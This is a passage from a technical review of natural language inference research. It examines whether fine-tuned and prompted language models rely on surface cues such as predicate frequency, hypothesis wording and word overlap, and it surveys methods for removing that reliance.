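"Got" and "acquired" mean nearly the same thing here, so the two pairs should be about equally hard, apart from any difficulty with the rarer word itself. Human readers could confirm this, and the researchers could drop pairs on which readers disagreed or balance the groups by how often readers got them right. They would also need to stop the hypothesis from revealing the label. In the table, "bought" appears as a hypothesis only in non-entailments. Adding the premise "Anna snapped up a house", which entails that she bought it, would help balance this. If every predicate were the hypothesis of as many entailments as non-entailments, a hypothesis-only model would have little to learn.

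The researchers would measure frequency on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 10 to 20 occurrences counts the same as from 1,000 to 2,000. They would count the whole predicate in its base form and discard pairs whose frequencies differ by less than, say, a factor of three. With an open model, they could count the predicates in its pretraining text. They should record the frequencies of the premise and hypothesis separately.

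They would then fine-tune the same starting model several times on each of several versions of the training data. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) is a good example of this on a different question, whether a model learns that a phrase like "explain me the answer" is odd from often reading the usual form, "explain the answer to me". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on three versions of the data, using five random seeds. One version tripled the frequency of the usual form for ten verbs, one made the two forms equally frequent, and one tripled the unusual form. Tripling the usual form raised the measured effect by 0.73, while tripling the unusual form lowered it by only 0.29. This asymmetry is evidence that the model was doing more than tracking frequency, and a single comparison before and after training couldn't have revealed it. The equivalent for NLI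 would be one training set in which entailed hypotheses more often have the more common predicate, one in which they more often have the rarer predicate, and one in which they have each equally often.

At test time, the prompt should contain either no solved examples or examples balanced for frequency. The test should also include random premises, in all four combinations of a common or rare premise with a common or rare hypothesis. After someone has removed accidental entailments by hand, the right answer is always "not entailed". A model that merely favors common hypotheses would accept them whether the premise is common or rare, while a model that compares the two frequencies would accept them more readily when the premise is rare.

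The last step is to test whether tuning changes the effect of frequency, which statisticians call an interaction. One way is to fit a logistic regression to the "entailed" answers:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{"entailed"}) = a + bE + cF_h - dF_p + T\,(a' + b'E + c'F_h - d'F_p)$$

Here $E$ is 1 for true entailments and 0 otherwise, $T$ is 1 for the tuned model and 0 for the untuned one, and the frequencies are logarithms. If $b'$ is positive, tuning has improved the model's judgement of entailment with frequency held fixed. If $c'$ is positive, tuning has strengthened a preference for common hypotheses, and if $d'$ is positive, it has strengthened a preference for rare premises. If the model has learned to compare the two frequencies, $c'$ and $d'$ should be about equal. The regression should also allow for differences in difficulty between item pairs and for differences between training runs.

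Detecting the changes of 1 to 4 points in the gap that followed RTE and MNLI training would need many more items than Levy/Holt has. If tuning changes whether a model is right on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 4.3 points with 220 items in each group. With 2,000 in each group it falls to about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a change of 4 points but not one of 1.

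## Whether fine-tuned and prompted models lean on other surface cues

Besides word frequency, a model can use two other patterns in NLI data to guess a label. One is the choice of words in the hypothesis, and the other is how many of those words also appear in the premise. Researchers had already studied both for years. If fine-tuning on NLI data teaches shortcuts in general, it should make models rely more on these cues too.

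### Hypotheses that give away their own labels

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI without the premises. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

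Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same thing using a small neural network and ten datasets. Their classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, generated automatically from annotations of the roles that people and things play in a sentence, it scored 86.6% without the premises, compared with 80.6% for the best published system with them.

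Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues to shortcuts crowd workers took to save effort. To write something true, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". SNLI's example about the animals outdoors probably encouraged this. To write something that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity.

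The researchers then called a test item easy if their classifier had labelled it correctly and hard if it hadn't, and scored three full NLI models on both groups. The best model got 93.4% of SNLI's easy items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On the first MNLI test set, it got 87.6% and 64.1%. This gap is much like the frequency gap and can be interpreted in the same two ways. The models did better where the cue worked, but they also got most of the hard items right, so they weren't only following the cue.

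This cue partly overlaps with the frequency cue, because the words that signal an entailment tend to be general, and general words tend to be common. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" really is more general than "dog", so removing the easy examples would also remove some genuine inference, which supports the middle view of frequency.

When language models write the data, they produce the same cues in a stronger form. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), three models received roughly the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and wrote new hypotheses for part of the dataset. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), reports that a classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral's,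 compared with 72% on the human-written original. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, and 97% of its hypotheses containing "outdoors" were entailments.

A classifier trained on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on other human ones (72%), so the link between wording and labels in human hypotheses was stronger in GPT-4's. Some of this came from the prompt, since many of the words that gave away the label appeared in the instructions. Still, the models associated much the same words with each label as people did, even though Proebsting and Poliak hadn't fine-tuned them on SNLI.

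### Word overlap

The second cue is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. They generated 30,000 test items, called HANS, in which that label is correct half the time. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

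The items cover three versions of the assumption. In some, the hypothesis uses the premise's words in a new order or with gaps. In others, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the rest, it is a complete clause from the premise, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Training on MNLI encourages a model to make this assumption. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn these cases as an exception and otherwise keep the assumption.

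Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on HANS items when the answer was "entailed". When it wasn't, they were in most cases right less than 10% of the time, and BERT scored 0% on the items that swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of item (75% and 77%).

HANS has a weakness that the directional part of Levy/Holt avoids. Every consistent item is an entailment and every adversarial item is a non-entailment, so a model with a general bias toward answering "entailed" would show the same gap. BERT's high accuracy on MNLI makes such a bias unlikely, but HANS sentences are short and artificial, and some feature of them other than the overlap could lead BERT to answer "entailed".

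### Tuning and prompting the same model

The 2019 result describes models after training, so it can't show what training changed. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large both before and after fine-tuning. They put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no". Then they fine-tuned the model in the same format on up to 512 MNLI examples per label.

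With fine-tuning, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3% on MNLI but fell from 62.6% to 54.8% on HANS. On the HANS items with reordered words, its final accuracy was 100% when the answer was "entailed" and below 10% when it wasn't. Fine-tuning on SNLI similarly lowered accuracy on a different test of word order, from 64.7% to 50.1%. The number of training examples seemed to matter more than how long the model trained on them.

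*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) repeated the comparison with BERT and recorded how quickly the change happens. In the table, K is the training sample size and the scores are percentages.

| K | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 |

By K = 32, BERT labeled nearly everything in HANS "entailed", while its MNLI score had risen by only 5 points. This is the clearest case of tuning creating a gap, but BERT had little ability to lose. Before training, it scored close to chance on both halves of HANS, so it had almost no gap. RoBERTa-large is more worrying because it had been doing better than chance.

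These are small models, and larger ones behave differently. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier researchers had compared prompting in huge models with fine-tuning in small ones. They gave OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters the same number of labelled examples, usually 16, either in the prompt or as training data. They tested both versions on the reordered-word items in HANS.

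| Model | RTE examples: tuning minus prompting | MNLI examples: tuning minus prompting |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | +12 | +9 |
| OPT-13B | +11 | +8 |
| OPT-30B | −2 | 0 |

The figures are percentage-point differences in average HANS accuracy. Fine-tuning did better than prompting at two of these sizes and about equally well at the largest. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also does better for the 30-billion model, but this seems to depend on choosing the version of the model from each training run that did best on HANS itself. The table uses the fairer method of choosing the version that did best on the original dataset. The prompted models were also a weak comparison, since most of those with MNLI examples scored near chance on HANS.

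So tuning doesn't always lower a model's HANS score, but a more recent result shows that a model can still have a strong shortcut when its score doesn't fall. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. These models are about the size of the smaller ones in the frequency study, and the adapters had the same rank.

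| Model | MNLI | HANS overall | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |

The gaps of 61 and 54 points don't show in the overall score of 70%, which on its own would suggest fair generalisation from MNLI to HANS. By the earlier two-rate calculation, Llama would infer the answer to 39% of the items and follow the overlap cue on almost all the rest. Mosbach and colleagues compared overall scores, so their better models could have had similar gaps that the comparison didn't reveal.

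Gao and colleagues don't report how either model did on HANS before tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning on 1,000 MNLI examples created the gap, widened it or narrowed it. Running the untuned models on HANS would take very little computing and would be the closest parallel to the frequency comparison.

The best before-and-after evidence for stronger models still comes from Stacey and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on SNLI. Both models then lost accuracy on a group of difficult datasets that included ANLI. The results are averages over five training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Greater reliance on SNLI's cues could explain a loss on ANLI, because ANLI's writers were trying to defeat models that had learned such cues. But Stacey and colleagues didn't sort the items by cue, and the models could also have lost accuracy by adopting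 SNLI's standard for what counts as neutral.

Comparing a fine-tuned encoder with a prompted language model is common but misleading. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa read and classify text, and they are usually far smaller than models that write. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), a BERT model trained on MNLI scored 52% on HANS and labeled 94.7% of its examples "entailed", while GPT-4o, given only a prompt, scored 82%. These results don't establish that fine-tuning caused the shortcut, because the two models also differ in size, design, pretraining data and instruction tuning.

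Stacey and colleagues' results show how much those other differences matter. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, another encoder, on all of SNLI, and it scored 53.2%, 41.5% and 37.1% on ANLI's three rounds. Gemini, fine-tuned on only 10,000 SNLI examples, scored 72.7%, 64.1% and 61.5%. Both models had NLI training, so most of the gap must come from something else.

### Prompted models on damaged sentences

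The newest study tests whether language models use these cues without any NLI fine-tuning. Besides the verb deletions described earlier, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted every noun from the premise and hypothesis. People find many of the resulting items hard or impossible to label. A model that still labels them correctly must be using something left in the text.

They tested eight language models. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 before instruction tuning (the base models). They used the other four through online services: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and used an existing RoBERTa-large model for ANLI.

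Because the models start from different scores, they measured the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on damaged ones, and $c$ is chance. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so $R$ is 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%.

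Damaged sentences also make language models favour one answer, which makes the models look worse than they are. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items and kept only 22% of its performance, measured by raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest, which raised the figure to 49%. They couldn't do this for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, whose services don't return answer scores, so the figures for those two may be too low.

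| System | MNLI, intact (accuracy) | MNLI without nouns ($R$) | ANLI without nouns ($R$) | MNLI, only nouns and verbs ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 24 | |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 19 | 38 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 14 | 33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 29 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 26 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 25 | 37 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 25 | 30 |
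| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 23 | |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 38 | |

With nouns removed, every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72% of its performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which were only prompted, kept almost as much on MNLI as RoBERTa, which had been trained on MNLI's labels. A model evidently doesn't need NLI fine-tuning to get MNLI items right from the remaining words.

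The last column shows the results of deleting everything except nouns and verbs. This removed the function words, including "no" and "not", and hurt MNLI performance much more than deleting nouns did. Negation is the strongest clue to a label in MNLI's hypotheses, but its loss probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Restoring the adverbs, a class that includes "never" and usually "not", raised OLMo 3 32B's score from 38% to 59%, but restoring the adjectives also raised it, to 55%.

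Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained their own hypothesis-only classifier and compared the MNLI items it got right with those it got wrong. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on the first group than on the second when nouns were removed, and 18.1 fewer when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, it lost more on the first group, which the researchers link to the missing function words, especially negation. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen3.8-27B behaved the same way, which is good evidence that these three models use the wording of the hypothesis. The models behind online services mostly didn't show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the first group than on the second when nouns were removed.

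Surface cues may not explain all of the difference between MNLI and ANLI. When only the numbers were deleted, the four open models lost 2 to 4% of their performance on MNLI and 29 to 35% on ANLI, so ANLI items often depend on a particular detail. Even a model that used no shortcuts would probably lose more on ANLI than on MNLI when words are deleted.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

MNLI has been on the web for years, so a model might recognise a damaged item because its pretraining data included the original. It would then score well without using inference or a surface cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

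In the first test for memorisation, Qwen3.8-27B had to supply a word hidden from an item. It got 43 to 70% of the hidden words right in datasets of sentence pairs, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the hidden words appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23 and 35%, and was no higher for MNLI than for ANLI. A second test, based on how probable a model finds the rarest words in an item, suggested that ANLI's first two rounds were the most familiar text for OLMo 3 32B.

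For the third and most direct check, the researchers searched an earlier version of OLMo's public pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MNLI's. They found almost none of the longer hypotheses from either dataset. So the model kept less on ANLI, even though more of ANLI's premises appeared in the searched data.

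They then compared items whose premises were in the data with items whose premises weren't, across four models, four sets of test items and five kinds of damage. Familiar premises didn't help. Of the 80 differences, 7 were statistically significant, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and they went in both directions.

A model can also answer correctly without the evidence if it already knows the answer. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance with no evidence passage, even though a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always answering "yes". This is the same behaviour as attestation bias. Robustness to deleted words can therefore have at least two causes, a cue in the wording or prior knowledge of the answer.

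### New items with and without the cues

The best evidence against memorisation comes from 368 items that no model could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write hypotheses for them. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. That left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the best-known cues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

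If models do well on damaged MNLI items because they remember them, the advantage should disappear on new items. If they use cues, the advantage should remain on new MNLI-style items and shrink on cue-free ones. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of performance kept on MNLI-style items, then on cue-free items.

| Model | Without nouns | Only nouns and verbs | Accuracy on intact cue-free items |
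|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72, 47 | 49, 71 | 97.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75, 57 | 50, 62 | 98.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73, 54 | 59, 74 | 94.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54, 45 | 50, 68 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60, 51 | 56, 69 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53, 49 | 46, 70 | 96.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52, 37 | 42, 68 | 93.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50, 42 | | 93.9 |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed. With about 150 items in each group, the standard error of a difference between two of these figures is roughly 8 points, so the result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is weak evidence on its own. When the function words were removed instead, as the next column shows, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items, by 12 to 26 points. This reversal is more convincing, because a simple difference in difficulty between the two styles wouldn't change direction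 depending on which words were removed.

However, the cue-free hypotheses are also longer than the MNLI-style ones, which seem to exaggerate MNLI's patterns, as GPT-4 exaggerated SNLI's. A classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style ones correctly but only 54.3% of MNLI's own. The models still kept 37 to 57% of their performance on cue-free items after the nouns were deleted, so much of the remaining performance does not depend on the cues the researchers ruled out.

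The new items show that the models didn't need to remember particular test items, but a model could still have learned the writing habits of NLI workers from MNLI's *training* examples, either on the web or in instruction data, and applied them to new sentences. "Prompted" therefore means only that nobody fine-tuned the model on NLI for this study. OLMo's base models make exposure to the training examples a less likely explanation, since they had no instruction tuning and the search found few MNLI hypotheses in the related pretraining data, but the search covered only test items.

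### Using a cue and being able to infer

The last column of that table matters most for the dispute about fine-tuning. With the best-known cues removed and the sentences intact, every model scored between 93 and 98%. The items were fairly easy, partly because the researchers had dropped any on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label, but cues can't explain these scores, since a hypothesis-only classifier got 41.9% of the same items right. So models that exploit cues in MNLI can also infer the answer when the cues aren't there.

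The same could be true of word frequency. On adversarial items, the frequency cue points to the wrong answer, so a model could score low even if it can judge the predicates.

McKenna and colleagues set aside 592 directional items in Levy/Holt because their two predicates were about equally common, so word frequency should give little help on them. Nobody seems to have used these items to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Scores on them should rise if fine-tuning on the entailment-graph data taught inference, but hardly change if it only strengthened the frequency cue. Other cues in the hypotheses would need checking first, since RoBERTa could predict many of Levy/Holt's directional labels without the premises.

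Whether a model reasons before it answers may also matter. Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight that does, kept about as much of its performance without nouns on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Unlike the other models, it did better on intact ANLI items (77.9%) than on intact MNLI items (71.8%). One explanation is that a model that works through the sentences relies less on surface cues. But this is a single model, tested on 400 items per task and scored by raw accuracy. Mistral Large 3, the other model scored that way, also had a smaller gap between the two tasks than most (36% and 23%). On the new items, Grok behaved like the other models, losing 22.7 points less without nouns on the MNLI-style items that a hypothesis-only classifier could label than on those it couldn't.

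## Whether different training data removes the reliance

Fine-tuning might strengthen models' reliance on word frequency because frequency usually predicts the right label in the training data, or it might do so whatever the data contain. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning models on data in which frequency doesn't predict the label. If the models then improved at inference without relying more on frequency, that would suggest the original training data caused the increased reliance, rather than fine-tuning itself.

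### Why models learn a cue that predicts the label

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. For one item, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. A model that knows nothing gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per item. Suppose the frequency cue is right for 70% of a corpus. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever label the cue suggests has an average loss of

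$$0.7\,(-\ln 0.7) + 0.3\,(-\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

When word frequency usually predicts the label, a model can reduce its loss by using that cue, without learning what any verb means. In a balanced corpus, where the cue is right only 50% of the time, the same predictions have an average loss of 0.78, which is worse than guessing. Balanced data should therefore avoid teaching the cue and also push a model that already uses it to stop.

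Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how far a cue should shift a prediction. They assume that the cue and the relevant content are unrelated once the label is known. For entailment, their formula amounts to

$$\text{odds of entailment} = \text{odds from content} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{entailed})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{not entailed})}$$

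If half the items in the 70% corpus are entailments, the last fraction is 7/3 when the hypothesis has the more common predicate and 3/7 when it has the rarer one. In the balanced corpus it is always 1. Suppose the meaning of the verbs makes an entailment 60% likely. In the 70% corpus, a more common predicate in the hypothesis raises this to 78%, and a rarer one lowers it to 39%, so the model gets the adversarial item wrong. The cue has less effect when the meaning of the verbs leaves little doubt. If the meaning makes the entailment 99% likely, a rarer predicate in the hypothesis lowers this only to 98%.

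These are the best possible predictions for that corpus, so a model that learns them has done exactly what it was trained to do. The assumption only partly fits word frequency, though, because the meaning and the frequency belong to the same verb.

### What would balance frequency

Adding adversarial entailments together with their converses remedies the reliance on word frequency. Adding only the converse of every directional pair balances the labels but leaves the shortcut in place, because the converse of an item consistent with the shortcut is also consistent with it.

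| Training data | Consistent items | Adversarial items | Cue is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 entailments | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| The same 10 and their converses | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| The same 20 items, 4 more adversarial entailments and their converses | 14 | 14 | 50% |

Weighting each of the six adversarial items by 7/3 in the loss has the same effect on the cue but teaches the model no new verbs.

Paraphrases are different because one direction is consistent with the frequency cue and the other is adversarial. Adding ten paraphrases and their converses to the 20 items in the second row would lower the cue's accuracy from 70% to 60%. But a model could learn to use frequency only for verbs that are related but not synonymous, and for those the cue would be as reliable as before.

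A properly balanced corpus would also need equal numbers of consistent and adversarial pairs at every size of frequency difference. If the consistent pairs mostly had a large difference, like "sprinted" and "ran", and the adversarial pairs had small ones, a model could learn to follow the frequency cue when the difference is large and reverse it when it is small.

### Rewriting, filtering and selecting examples

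*Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of the many ways researchers have tried to remove cues other than word frequency from NLI data. In one, people created counterfactual versions of SNLI items by rewriting the premise and, separately, the hypothesis. This made the label harder to predict from the hypothesis alone and made models more resistant to that cue. It wouldn't necessarily balance word frequency, because someone who turns an entailed hypothesis into one that doesn't follow may well choose a narrower, rarer verb.

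Another method, z-filtering, discards examples until the labels are evenly distributed for each known cue, such as a particular word or the length of the hypothesis. Training BERT-based models on the filtered data slightly improved their scores on SNLI and MNLI. Predicate frequency would be easy to add as another cue.

AFLite repeatedly removes the examples that are easiest for a classifier to label, so it doesn't need a list of cues. After training on SNLI data filtered this way, RoBERTa-large scored 94.1% on the HANS items that reuse the premise's words in a new order. It scored 46.3% where the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and 38.5% where it was a complete clause. So a general filter can leave a model much more reliant on some cues than on closely related ones.

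The WANLI dataset was better at improving scores on several tests at once. GPT-3 wrote new pairs modelled on difficult MNLI examples, and people revised and labelled them. Models trained on its 107,885 pairs scored 11% higher on HANS and 9% higher on ANLI than models trained on MNLI. But a 2020 comparison of methods for countering known cues found that none reduced reliance on all of them. Stacey and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that training a model not to use one cue can make it rely more on others.

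Stacey and colleagues also tried putting harder examples into SNLI training data, but many of these appeared to be mislabelled. They replaced up to 500 of GPT-4o-mini's 10,000 training examples per label. Choosing examples that a previously tuned model had got wrong didn't help, and 54% of the 50 they checked by hand appeared to have the wrong label. Choosing examples that the model was unsure about raised accuracy on the challenging datasets from 59.62% to 61.07%, still below the 64.75% GPT-4o-mini scored before any tuning. About 24% of those labels looked wrong, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data.

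Balancing the entailment-graph data could cause the same problem. A program chose the positive pairs, possibly using a score that favoured common hypotheses, so the few adversarial positives may include many mislabelled pairs. Giving the adversarial positives more weight would also increase the effect of those errors.

### Brief tuning on challenge items

A model might need only a few examples to stop using a cue. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tested this with two small NLI models that predate today's language models. They first trained the models on MNLI, then briefly on items designed to make them fail. They attributed the failures to a lack of variety in MNLI if the models recovered on those items and kept their original scores, and to the models themselves if nothing changed.

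Naik and colleagues had built the challenge items in 2018, adding "and true is true" to some hypotheses, which increases the share of words missing from the premise, and "and false is not true" to others, which adds a misleading negation. After further training on just 100 examples of either kind, one of the models recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy and kept its score on ordinary items. Further training barely helped with spelling mistakes or very long premises.

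On items about numbers, both models recovered completely, one of them after 100 examples, but got substantially worse at ordinary MNLI items. They probably hadn't learned arithmetic and had apparently swapped one shortcut for another. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on this test, because 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar tradeoff for RoBERTa-large on inferences from tables. Tuning it on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved its score on other counterfactual examples but lowered its scores on the original tests.

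The same thing could happen with word frequency. A model tuned only on adversarial pairs could learn to prefer the rarer hypothesis, which would close the gap and then reverse it. To prevent this, the extra training would have to include consistent pairs too. Liu and colleagues tested each tuned model only on ordinary items and on the kind of challenge it had been trained on, so their results don't show whether training that reduces reliance on one cue also reduces reliance on another.

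### Down-weighting items that a cue can solve

Researchers can also keep all the data and give less weight to items that a model can solve from a cue alone. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, did this with a 14-million-parameter model and SNLI. A second model, which saw only the hypotheses, set the weight of each training item:

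$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

Here $c$ is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gave to any label, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Accuracy hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of items, down from 49.85%.

That fall is hard to interpret because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The first figure can't be right for this comparison, since a main model with 89.1% accuracy would then have to agree with the hypothesis-only model on at least 46.8% of items. If the second is right, a perfect model would agree with it on 45.8% of items, so the weighting removed about all of the agreement beyond that level. The tuned model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

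The formula would not correct for frequency in the earlier 70% corpus. A model that used only the sign of the frequency difference would have a confidence of 0.7 on every item, right or wrong, so every item would get the same weight. Dividing instead by the probability that the cue-only model gives to the *correct* label would balance the corpus. Consistent items would get a weight of 1/0.7 and adversarial ones 1/0.3, so the two groups would have equal total weight.

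Older results suggest that such methods don't make models better at NLI in general. Stacey and colleagues list published results for BERT models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI's two test sets. One method, which combined the main model with a cue-only model, lowered accuracy by 0.79 and 0.49 points. Another, which gave biased examples less weight, lowered accuracy by 0.82 points on one test set and raised it by 0.02 on the other.

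### Gradient-aware training

Most of these methods need someone to name the cue. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead try to detect shortcuts from a training item's gradient, the direction in which training on that item would change the model's weights. They compare it with the gradient from a separate set of examples on which shortcuts don't work. An item counts less in training if its gradient points in a different direction, or if it mostly affects how the model predicts the final answer rather than the reasoning steps before it. The method also removes part of the gradients of suspicious items.

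They tested the new method on three invented tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first was at least 5. In each task, 70% of the 2,000 training examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. Averaged over the tasks, ordinary fine-tuning produced 68.8% accuracy where the shortcut gave the right answer and 19.4% where it didn't. The new method produced 92.5% and 87.9%. Where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the best competing method scored 54.6%, and a method that used information about which examples followed the shortcut scored 36.0%.

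This is a large improvement, but the model had only 3.2 million parameters, and each task contained a single planted shortcut, so it's unclear whether the method would remove several at once. The method also used 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule, and Cao and colleagues don't report the effect of adding those examples to the training data. Applying the method to word frequency would require validation examples that are sound, balanced entailments, and anyone who had enough of those could train on them directly. The check on reasoning steps wouldn't apply to the models in the frequency study, because their training answers contained no reasoning.

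### Balanced training compared with correction at test time

Matton and colleagues changed the model's inputs without changing the trained model. They made a version of each test item for each possible value of the cue, then averaged the model's answers across the versions. They compared this with fine-tuning on balanced data, which makes their study the most useful one here, although neither of its tasks is NLI.

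In the first task, models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion. In the second, they decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was gender. In the skewed training data, one value of the cue appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed these proportions. The table gives the average score of six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

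| Models | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Tuned on skewed data | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Tuned on skewed data, answers averaged over edits | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Tuned on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The untuned models did terribly on the maths task, presumably because they agreed with opinions that were usually wrong in the test data. Fine-tuning on balanced data brought them well above chance. So the right data can largely undo a habit that a model had before fine-tuning, and the difference between the second and fourth rows comes from the data alone. (These models learned only from the answers. When training covered the input text as well, averaging over edits scored 0.725 on maths, slightly better than balanced training at 0.688.)

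This is good evidence that the corpus can cause the reliance, but an opinion sentence is much easier to separate from the question than a verb's frequency is from its meaning. Using the editing method on entailment would require, for example, replacing "acquired" with "got" and averaging the answers to the two versions, but many verbs have no synonym that is much more common or much rarer. The method also corrects only the cue that someone has chosen to edit.

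### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

Another possibility is to change how models learn from the labels. Miralles-González and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning. The model reasoned through each item several times, ending each attempt with a label, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. The table gives accuracy before and after this training for compressed versions of the models.

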